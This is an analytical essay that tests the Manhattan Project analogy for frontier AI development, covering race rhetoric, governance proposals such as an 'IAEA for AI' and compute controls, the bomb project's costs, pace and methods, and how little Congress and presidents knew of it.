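# Is AI development like a wartime mobilisation? The Manhattan Project comparison and what it implies for oversight

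## The comparison and how to test it

The Manhattan Project was the US-led programme, run by the US Army from 1942, that built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists and engineers had to obtain enough of a material whose atoms split in a chain reaction, then pack it together fast enough to explode. They pursued two such materials. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that factories had to separate from the far more common uranium-238. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so reactors had to make it. By the summer of 1945 the project had a working bomb of each type, and in August American aircraft dropped them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In their 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina put the cost at $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. The project was part of a wartime mobilisation, in which a country redirects a large share of its money,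 people and industry to one urgent aim, usually by government order.

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, work in a very different setting. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell their current models to the public while they develop the next ones. Their main method is scaling: a model generally becomes more capable as its makers increase its number of internal components and the data and computing power used to train it. Each major advance takes exponentially more investment, as Fortune (2025) explained when OpenAI released GPT-5. To meet that cost, OpenAI formed Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that aims to put up to $500 billion into AI data centres by 2029. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual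 work. Superintelligence is a further stage, AI that would far exceed even the most capable people.

### Who makes the comparison

American officials invoke the bomb project mostly to call for speed. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the wartime project enriched uranium, and announced the start of "Manhattan Project 2". According to the public radio station WPLN, he said the United States had to win this race as it had to win the first. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that a congressional commission had already recommended a programme on the Manhattan model in 2024. The White House (2025) used the same precedent to launch its Genesis Mission for AI in science. A race here means a contest in which each side hurries because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival may get there first.

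Others use the same history as a warning. Windows Central reported that shortly before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared its development to the Manhattan Project on a podcast and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask "What have we done?" He also complained that there were "no adults in the room". TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* called this somewhat disingenuous from the man in charge of the product. The complaint also fits the comparison awkwardly, because J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, answered to an Army general, while Altman runs the company.

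The warnings draw different lessons from the Manhattan Project. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) describes the bomb's scientists as people who saw the science advance faster than society's safeguards and lacked the authority to impose limits. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) concludes from the same events that scientists have considerable influence and a matching responsibility. Both can be right about different moments. Individuals could withhold their work, as the physicist Lise Meitner did when she refused to join the project, according to Scientific American, but this gave them no say over what the Army did with a finished bomb.

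The proposals for new institutions borrow from the period after the Manhattan Project, when governments were trying to contain nuclear technology. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Altman has suggested a counterpart to the American regulator of nuclear power plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and argued that AI companies should copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear plants. These are proposals for oversight, meaning the power of people outside a programme to learn what it is doing, judge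 it, and change or stop it. They do not support a crash programme, although both ideas are called the nuclear analogy.

### The objections

The most common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the bomb was a weapon. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue this in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the atom's main geopolitical use is in weapons, while AI has uses in nearly every sector. They also argue that even an old, crude bomb transforms the strategic position of the state that owns it, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They accept that superintelligence might give its first builder a lasting advantage, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. This concession matters because people who call for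 a Manhattan Project for AI usually have such an advantage in mind.

Another objection is that private firms lead AI development. The wartime government used contractors such as Chrysler and DuPont but owned the project, whereas the South China Morning Post argued that Washington has now gone from owner to tenant. This matters for oversight because a government that doesn't own the enterprise has to negotiate or legislate where an owner could give orders.

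AI development also has no single finished product. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the bomb made sense as a goal because nobody could doubt an explosion and because its effect was immediate. They argue that AGI has neither property. No threshold of capability has special significance, people define AGI in many ways, and even a very capable system changes the economy only as people adopt it, which took decades with earlier technologies. Their argument about thresholds is stronger than their argument about timing, because they accept that AI that improves AI research could bring sudden jumps, and they want early warning systems for this.

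Martin and Halina's essay remains the most systematic list of differences, but parts of it have aged badly. Their five points deserve separate verdicts.

Their first argument was that the bomb project could draw on half a century of atomic physics, whereas nobody yet understood the principles of intelligence, so heavy spending on AI would be much riskier. There is still no agreed theory of intelligence, but the spending has succeeded anyway, because scaling improved OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 without one.

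Martin and Halina next argued that the bomb was a well-defined problem, while researchers could not agree on what would count as AGI. That point still holds, and Narayanan and Kapoor made much the same one six years later. But Martin and Halina also assumed that, AGI aside, there were only many narrow systems, such as one to play chess and another to write cake recipes, with no overarching project to compare to the Manhattan Project. That assumption no longer holds, because general-purpose models now fill the gap between narrow systems and AGI. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 could search the web and use tools while reasoning, and some prominent commentators were calling it a kind of AGI.

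The Manhattan Project and AI development do largely differ in how concentrated their experts are. Refugees from Europe and young American physicists worked towards one goal under military secrecy, while AI specialists are spread across competing firms.

The essay's claims about money are out of date. Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project was near "Manhattan-like numbers", and that such sums probably required a rich state at war. Stargate, a commercial joint venture, has since set a target in peacetime of more than ten times their $30 billion figure, though this is a target and not money spent.

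The last difference they identified was the fear of a Nazi bomb, which drove the Allied scientists. They thought worries about AI did not "quite reach that scale". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some people's fear of AI has therefore reached that scale, but it has different implications. The physicists had a reason to hurry because they feared that an enemy would get the bomb first, while Hubinger fears the technology itself, whoever builds it, which is a reason to slow down.

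### Can an analogy teach without a close likeness?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, draws on 43 studies to argue against dropping the comparison, despite the many differences. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up the reference lists of the works she selected. Each study had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or regulation. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case, made no recommendation, or only sought to extend existing treaties to particular uses of AI.

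The studies fall into four problem areas:

- The early development and control of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and infers that rivals would stay close behind even a very secret AI project.
- International security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for dominance because rivals could sabotage their AI infrastructure.
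- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and the most criticised one.
- Domestic safety regulation, with proposals such as a duty on developers to demonstrate that a risk lies below a set threshold before they proceed.

Hatz's central finding is that scholars use the analogy in several ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike, though some common ground helps. Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, and the radical proposals of the 1940s make bold ideas for AI easier to discuss. Differences between the two technologies also help show what will not work for AI. Because her selection rules favour authors who already thought the comparison worth making, the review is only weak evidence that their lessons are correct, though it is good evidence of how scholars use the analogy.

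The proposal for an "IAEA for AI" is a fair test of the comparison. The IAEA can carry out inspections because a nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce physical materials that inspectors can account for. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the chips and processing time that companies use to train and run models, but Horowitz and Kahn think it a poor one. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and a trained model is software that its holders can copy indefinitely. An agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore miss much of what it was meant to control.

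That result is negative but specific, and researchers have built on it. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, keep only the logic of controlling an input. Chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and releasing a trained model can defeat the control. Mauricio Baker goes further and argues that verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, might become manageable for AI if it concentrates on hardware and the methods are ready in time.

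Hatz is right about this example. Researchers learned where to look by seeing where the comparison failed, although they did not learn whether hardware controls would succeed. Horowitz and Kahn start from the same facts about chips and conclude that work on nuclear models takes effort away from standards bodies like those that govern civil aviation. The nuclear precedent does not settle that disagreement, which depends on how long a few firms will dominate chip production and how much a developer can do without the best chips.

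### Three kinds of pace and five questions

If differences can be as useful as similarities, a general verdict on whether AI "is like" the Manhattan Project has little value, and particular programmes have to be compared on particular points. Speed comes up most often, and it can mean at least three things. The first is the pace of spending. The second is the pace of technical progress, which includes both getting the technology to work and improving it. The third is the pace of government decisions, which is how quickly officials and legislators find out what is happening, choose a course and act on it.

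Spending, technical progress, government decisions and adoption can move at different speeds. If each improvement in a model costs several times the last, spending can accelerate while technical progress holds steady. The Manhattan Project got rapid results for its money in part because the necessary physics was already in place. At Oak Ridge, Wright called for faster technical progress, whereas Posner complains about the gap between technical progress and government decisions. A government could close some of that gap by deciding faster, without slowing any laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor put much weight on adoption, which proceeds at its own pace.

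Five questions then allow a bomb programme, a vaccine programme and a set of AI companies to stand side by side.

1. How long did it take to get from the decision to the result? Martin and Halina count three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to two types of working bomb. For AI, someone has to say first what the result is: a model, a data centre, or some measured level of ability.
2. What share of the economy did the effort take? Sums of money from different decades mislead, and a share also gives some idea of what a halt would cost. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, passes on the remark that winding down the bomb project would have caused no stock market crash.
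3. Who could order a stop? Gibbons likens the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because single individuals decide whether to release a powerful model. The likeness is weaker for stopping, since the head of one company can halt only that company.
4. What did the overseers know? A legislature with full legal power over a programme cannot use it if nobody has told the members what the programme is for.
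5. What happened when the reason for haste weakened? Germany's defeat in May 1945 removed the original motive for the atomic bomb, and the leaders of Los Alamos chose to speed up, as Klare (2025), in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*, observes. Whether other programmes behaved the same way bears heavily on any plan to race now and slow down later.

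## The Manhattan Project in 1943: speed, money and method

The Manhattan Project's reputation for speed comes from the second half of the effort to build the bomb. It took about two and a half years to get from President Franklin Roosevelt's approval of full-scale factories, on 28 December 1942, to the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin four years before that approval, in December 1938, and the American effort was small for most of those four years. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, divides the time from the discovery to the explosion into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. By his count, the government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the three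 before them.

### From Einstein's letter to the Army

Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939, warning that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that the German government seemed to be backing the research. An adviser presented the letter's main points to Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt set up a committee within days. The first government money, $6,000, came in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the US Energy Department.

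Scientific doubt, as well as bureaucracy, contributed to the delay. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who later built the first reactor, thought a bomb unlikely, a defensible view given what physicists then knew. The obvious way to split uranium-235 was with slow neutrons, but such a reaction would blow the metal apart before much of it had reacted. As late as May 1941, an American review panel discussed bombs only in terms of slow neutrons and thought none could be ready before 1945.

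The change came in July 1941, when a British scientific committee, code-named MAUD, reported that fast neutrons would work, that about ten kilograms of sufficiently pure uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. The two-year estimate was much too optimistic (the American panel's estimate of 1945 proved right), but officials now had a specific plan to cost and debate. According to Ord, the head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and this came out only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Gosling gives more of the credit to Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office. Bush received a draft that July and took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October.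 Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to go on to production without further permission.

Two months later the United States was at war. Roosevelt approved Bush's next report in January 1942, and in March he wrote that time was "very much of the essence". That summer the Army's Corps of Engineers took over construction, and on 13 August it set up the Manhattan Engineer District. The district's first commander hesitated over a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted him to buy at once. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had acted to obtain the land.

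On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building factories. The next day, in a racket court under the stands of a Chicago sports field, Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt.

### Why 1943 was the year of commitment

The plants Roosevelt approved that December relied mainly on three processes. Two separated uranium-235 from uranium-238 using their slight difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more readily. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply into a separate collector. The third process used reactors to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists could then extract because it is a different element.

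None of these processes had gone beyond the laboratory. By the November meetings that settled the plan, the gaseous diffusion group at Columbia University had produced no uranium-235, and nobody could make a satisfactory barrier, a membrane with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Chemists had isolated the first visible traces of plutonium only in August, and a production plant would have to run their procedure at about a billion times the laboratory scale.

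Construction went ahead on all three anyway. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, workers broke ground for the electromagnetic plant on 18 February 1943 and for an experimental plutonium reactor the same month. In September they began the main gaseous diffusion building, although the project still had no barrier for it. Oppenheimer arrived at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in mid-March. At Hanford, Washington, the Army began buying half a million acres for plutonium production, and work on the first big reactor's water plant started on 27 August.

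Spending shows the same jump. In a comment on *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, reproduces the monthly spending table from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The table lists $2.0 million for January 1943 and $68.0 million for November, a 34-fold rise in ten months. Even so, 1943 accounts for less than a fifth of the project's spending through 1945. Most of the spending came in 1944, on factories that Groves and his contractors had begun the year before.

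Gosling would disagree that there was a single turning point. In his account, Roosevelt's approval in December 1942 followed a series of smaller decisions, and the essential pieces were in place by January 1942. That fairly describes how the government decided. But stopping the project in mid-1942 would have meant cancelling some studies and a few contracts, while stopping it at the end of 1943 would have meant abandoning three industrial complexes and the towns around them.

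### How the project bought speed

Groves thought time was worth more than money. In October 1942, when the Chicago scientists could not settle on a reactor design, he gave them a week to decide. He told them that even a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue several designs if no single one stood out.

The wider programme already worked on that principle. In May 1942 its scientific leaders considered four ways of making bomb material. They could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they dropped one, a centrifuge that would separate uranium by spinning it as a gas, because parts of the test model kept failing. They carried on with the other three at full scale.

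This proved useful in a way nobody had planned. By the summer of 1944, neither uranium plant looked able to produce enough weapons-grade material by itself. Groves's staff ended up running them in series after a third process, thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes between a hot wall and a cold one. The government's uranium committee had passed it over in 1940, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy. After Oppenheimer drew Groves's attention to Abelson's work, Groves gave a contractor ninety days to bring 2,142 thermal diffusion columns into operation. Abelson's own plant had 100. The thermal plant enriched the uranium slightly, the gaseous diffusion plant enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant brought it to weapons grade.

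Parallel work also meant paying for things the project hardly used, such as $27 million for plants to make heavy water, a substitute in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. It also did not stop the project from abandoning the centrifuge too early. Small teams got the centrifuge working after the war, and it proved about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Ord argues that the necessary improvements used existing engineering techniques, and that the wartime teams had settled too quickly on one basic design. If he is right, the project missed its best way of separating uranium because it hurried.

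The project also saved time by overlapping stages that engineers normally take in order. A manufacturer would usually develop a process in the laboratory, try it in a small pilot plant, correct the faults and only then build the factory. In November 1942 Groves and the project's military committee decided to go straight to full scale. Builders broke ground on the electromagnetic plant a month before they had a final design, and draughtsmen could not produce blueprints fast enough for the construction crews. The contractors started one part of the plant before they had formal authorisation.

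In January 1943 Groves demanded that the first "racetrack", an oval of 96 separation tanks between huge magnets, be running by 1 July. Operators could not try it out until autumn. Then tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. In December Groves shut the racetrack down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would probably have exposed many of these faults, but building and testing one would also have taken time. It is hard to tell from this case alone whether skipping one saved months overall.

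Gosling's statement that the project eliminated the pilot stage entirely fits the uranium plants, but his own account shows that it is too strong for plutonium. DuPont wanted a smaller reactor and a trial separation plant at Oak Ridge before it built Hanford, and got both. The reactor started up on 4 November 1943. The trial plant showed that the chosen chemical process did not suit one of the later steps, in time for Hanford to adopt a different process for that step.

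The Oak Ridge reactor also revealed a more serious problem. Its plutonium contained a form of the element that would set off the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, the simple design that fires one piece of material into another. In July 1944 Los Alamos gave up on a plutonium gun. The only alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, and it still looked unlikely to work. By then the first Hanford reactor was almost complete, so the project had built most of what it needed to produce plutonium before anyone knew how to make a bomb from it.

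Speed also depended on getting materials ahead of other users, because the war had made almost everything scarce. One of Groves's first acts was to obtain a higher priority rating for the project's materials. Even with that rating, the Army could not get enough copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge, so it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury and wound the coils with that. At Hanford, landowners took the Army to court over the prices it offered, and the officer in charge settled with them to save time.

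Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the electricity produced in the United States, according to generation records that Cameron Reed found. Gosling's much higher figure, a seventh by the end of the war, is a popular claim but does not match those records. The historian Alex Wellerstein cited them in reply to a similar claim in the comments under his own article on the project's costs.

Groves had unusual freedom to act on all this. He did not have to persuade a ministry or a board each time a forecast changed, and secrecy spared him most of the usual political arguments. When Los Alamos warned in July 1943 that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated, he agreed to double the size of the electromagnetic complex. A year later, with gaseous diffusion in trouble, he backed a completely new design of separation unit. He could keep a technical setback from turning into months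 of argument about money, though the first racetrack showed that he could not make an unready technology work by the date he chose.

### DuPont and the contractors

The Army relied on private companies to design and run its factories. The engineering firm Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, Tennessee Eastman operated it, and Westinghouse and General Electric supplied equipment. Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. These companies already had engineers, purchasing departments and experienced managers, which the Army would have needed years to assemble.

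DuPont had the hardest job, producing plutonium. Groves began trying to recruit the company in September 1942, appealing to patriotism and citing the president's personal interest. Its managers warned that nobody yet knew whether the chain reaction would work, and that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely. They accepted anyway, for the company's actual costs plus one dollar. DuPont was still stung by accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, and it also promised to hand all patents to the government and to leave the bomb business when the war ended.

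The arrangement upset many of the scientists in Chicago, who had invented the reactor and were now advising a chemical firm. Some complained that DuPont was too cautious, particularly because its engineers had put far more tubes for uranium into the Hanford reactor than the physicists' design required.

On 27 September 1944 the reactor started up, ran well for about three hours and then began to lose power. By the next evening it had stopped. It restarted by itself the following morning, then faded again. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium splits and that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Xenon built up until it stopped the reaction, which could resume as the gas decayed. The engineers overcame the effect by loading more uranium. They could do this only because the reactor had spare tubes, since it was by then too radioactive for major alterations. The first irradiated uranium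 came out on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945. The project hurried almost everywhere, but here it kept its schedule because a contractor had insisted on a margin for error.

### Where the money and the people went

The Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives estimated spending by site to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

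| Site or purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oak Ridge, all plants and services | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together received more than twenty times as much money as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The gaseous diffusion plant alone cost $512 million, about seven times as much as the laboratory. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, finds that 73% of the total was spent on plant rather than operations. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer had told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also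 would be no atomic bomb."

The Manhattan Project cost far more than early forecasts, though the size of the overrun depends on which forecast is used. The Federation of American Scientists puts the total at five times the original estimate. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for Congress, cites an earlier estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project spent $1.3 billion in that period, nearly nine times as much.

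The workforce grew as abruptly as the spending. According to Wellerstein, contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, or about one in five hundred American workers. Less than two years earlier, the project had existed mostly on paper. Turnover was high, averaging 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford, where people resigned for reasons ranging from illness to the living conditions. Wellerstein estimates that, counting those who left, about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended. The estimate is rough because he assumes a steady rate of turnover and counts every hire as a different person. Los Alamos accounted for little of the workforce, with a couple of thousand people at most on his chart.

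### What share of the economy did it take?

Two figures are given for the project's share of American output, about 0.4% and about 0.9%, and they measure different things. Berg and Ho (2025) use 0.4% for the peak in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, and Stine and Ord give the same figure. Readers can check the share against the monthly accounts, using the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product* series for output.

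| Year | Project spending ($ million) | US GDP ($ million) | Share of that year's GDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1942 | 16.1 | 165,952 | 0.01% |
| 1943 | 344.6 | 203,084 | 0.17% |
| 1944 | 939.4 | 224,447 | 0.42% |
| 1945 | 610.3 | 228,007 | 0.27% |

For the peak year the sum is 939.4 ÷ 224,447 = 0.0042, or 0.42%. Epoch AI's figure is therefore correct.

The higher figure appears to come from dividing the cost of the whole project by one year's output. If the total is $2 billion and the year is 1945, the result is $2,000 million ÷ $228,007 million, or about 0.9%. This is a reasonable way to express the total size of the effort. Ord's similar calculation gives about 0.75% because he stops counting in August 1945 and uses a different figure for output. But the United States never devoted 0.9% of its economy to the bomb at any one time. Spending peaked at $111.4 million in August 1944, and twelve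 months at that rate would have come to $1,337 million, or 0.60% of that year's GDP.

An annual figure for AI should be compared with the 0.4%, which Berg and Ho convert into about $122 billion a year in the American economy of 2025. Using 0.9% instead would give about $275 billion and make a year of AI investment look less than half as large.

Either share is small for a project that people remember as a national mobilisation. The country mobilised for the war as a whole, which cost the United States about $296 billion. Ord estimates that the country spent three times as much on tanks as on the bomb, and that the whole atomic programme cost about as much as nine days of fighting. The project could grow so fast partly because it had first call on scarce goods and needed only a small part of an economy that the government had already turned over to war production.

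### What the planners knew in advance

Money and authority could speed up the project because much of the remaining work would go faster with more money and labour. Ord distinguishes between insight, where a few gifted people make a sudden breakthrough, and grind, where progress comes steadily from spending and effort. Separating uranium was mostly grind once the methods existed. Science took only 8% of the budget, but more money could not have produced many more first-rate physicists before the war ended. The United States already had unusually many, partly because Hitler had driven so many out of Europe.

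Martin and Halina were right that the project inherited most of its basic physics, but it still had to work out the quantities. At the start of 1943 nobody had confirmed that plutonium gives off the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. The estimate of how much material a bomb would require had doubled during 1942, even before the warning from Los Alamos in July 1943. As late as April 1945, Groves could only estimate that each bomb would have the force of between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945).

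The project's goal was much clearer than the numbers. Jones (1985), in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, describes the task at Los Alamos as the practical one of devising a weapon of unmatched power. Stine contrasts this with later American energy research, which had to serve several aims at once and produce something that private customers would buy. The government was the bomb's only customer, and the bomb did not have to make a profit. Groves could therefore judge each proposal by whether it would bring a usable weapon sooner.

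The project also had the advantage that a single test could show whether a bomb worked. Los Alamos was confident enough in the uranium bomb to send it into combat without a test explosion. It was less sure of the plutonium bomb, which used an untried implosion design, until a test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 showed that it worked.

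## Who oversaw the Manhattan Project

In 1943 nine men had authority over the whole Manhattan Project, none of them a member of Congress. Roosevelt had chosen to keep the number small. In October 1941 Bush brought him the British findings and mentioned that British scientists also advised their government on how to use such a weapon. Roosevelt reserved those questions for a few senior officials. Ord recounts that Bush then told the American scientists only to help make the bomb, and not to discuss or suggest policy.

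### Roosevelt, two committees and a general

Only Roosevelt could commit the country to the project or make agreements about it with other governments. The Top Policy Group served under him. Its members were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and the chemist James Conant, who worked closely with Bush. In June 1942 the group recommended the large expansion that brought in the Army, and it kept broad authority over policy afterwards.

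A conference of senior officials set up the Military Policy Committee in September 1942 to exercise detailed control over the project. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and a general and an admiral represented the Army and Navy. The committee's first full report to its superiors, the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), describes it as in charge of developing and manufacturing the bombs and of planning their use. Groves sat with the committee and carried out its decisions. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (June 1943) describes the work as under Groves's "immediate supervision" and the committee's "general direction".

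In practice the people at the top depended on what the committee chose to send them. Its December 1942 report disclosed a good deal. It put the cost at about $400 million and proposed that Roosevelt ask Congress for $315 million of this early in 1943. It also mentioned a very slight chance that the plutonium process could destroy all life over a large area, and recommended that the government, not the contractors, bear such risks.

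In the spring of 1943, according to its *Minutes of Meetings*, the Military Policy Committee heard that the project would need roughly $850 million, more than twice the December figure. The committee agreed to make no report to higher authority for the time being and to revisit the matter in about August, because the estimate was unsettled and it hoped to drop some of the plants. But Roosevelt had approved a much cheaper programme, and since most of the money was still unspent, his advisers would have had more freedom to reconsider that spring than at any later time.

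At the same meeting the members discussed where to drop the first bomb. Most favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, where a bomb that failed to explode would sink in water too deep for easy salvage. With the project's commander present, the committee was therefore supervising construction, deciding when to tell its superiors about the cost, and considering targets.

Roosevelt received regular reports but did not keep them. Marshall and Stimson delivered them by hand, and the papers went back to Groves. In an April 1945 memorandum, Groves described this as a way to have only one store of secret documents. It also made it hard for anyone else to compare one report with the next. Many years later, Groves recalled that Roosevelt had asked in December 1944 about using the bomb against Germany. If Groves remembered correctly, the president had not followed the planning closely, because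 by then the planners expected to use the bomb only against Japan.

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 gave one outside party, Britain, a formal veto over the bomb's use. Neither Britain nor the United States could use it against another country without the other's consent. The War Department first explained the bomb to congressional leaders six months later.

### How Congress paid for the bomb

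The project's first large sums came from money that Congress had already approved for the Army's engineers. Later it also drew on an account called "Expediting Production". Both budget titles were broad enough to cover almost any factory. By the end of 1943, Groves had spent about $361 million from these funds.

The Senate came close to discovering the project in June 1943. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a special committee on waste and corruption in war production, which had begun asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, the site of the Hanford plant. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* recounts that Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigation. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. Truman was the legislator best placed to examine the project, and he dropped his inquiry into the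 site on the word of the official whose department was running it.

Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State, and the wartime censors got the story withdrawn. The committee also decided to visit Pasco, but the War Department refused, as Under Secretary Patterson (1945) reminded Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*.

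By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming financial year, more than existing accounts could cover. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes their meeting on 18 February with House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the majority and minority leaders in Rayburn's office. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the likely power of a bomb, and Marshall described its place in the strategy for winning the war. The three congressmen promised their full support and agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators received a similar briefing in June.

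These seven were in a weak position to judge what they heard. In *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a 2024 Statecraft interview, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says that one senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and warned not to tell even his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma, wrote in his memoirs that he had never heard of fission. The seven could not take advice from anyone outside the project, and all the experts they met wanted the money. Edmondson also read the floor debates on the bill that contained $800 million for the bomb under "expediting production", and found no real debate about what was in it.

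Some other members knew there was a secret project but not its purpose. Patterson and Marshall had told a House subcommittee, in closed session, that the project was partly responsible for the large requests for the two accounts. In February 1945 Patterson told another subcommittee that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, but he declined to answer several further questions. The members did not object.

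Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to satisfy. He had heard stories of waste and had wanted to inspect the project a year earlier, but Patterson had talked him out of it. On 24 February 1945 he told Patterson and Groves that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Patterson later advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

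Stimson and a senior Republican on the committee, John Taber, then persuaded Engel not to object on the floor of the House, in return for a visit. In May Engel and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge with Groves as their guide, and they left convinced that the government had spent the money well. By the end of March, before the visit, the project had already used nearly $1.5 billion, about four-fifths of what it would spend by the end of 1945. Engel's persistence got him an answer to his question about waste, but he was never asked to decide whether the country should build such a weapon or how it should use it.

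### What Truman learned, and when

Truman replaced Wallace as vice president in January 1945, and nobody told him about the bomb. Wallace had sat in the Top Policy Group, so after the change Roosevelt was the only elected official in the chain of authority. Roosevelt died on 12 April. Stimson mentioned the project to Truman soon after Truman took office. On 24 April he wrote to ask for a proper talk about "a highly secret matter" (Stimson, 1945, *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*).

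Truman received his full briefing the next day. Groves brought a 23-page memorandum on the project, and Stimson brought a three-page one on its consequences, in which he warned that the United States could not expect to keep its monopoly. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Groves remembered that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. Groves was relieved that the new president showed no concern about the cost.

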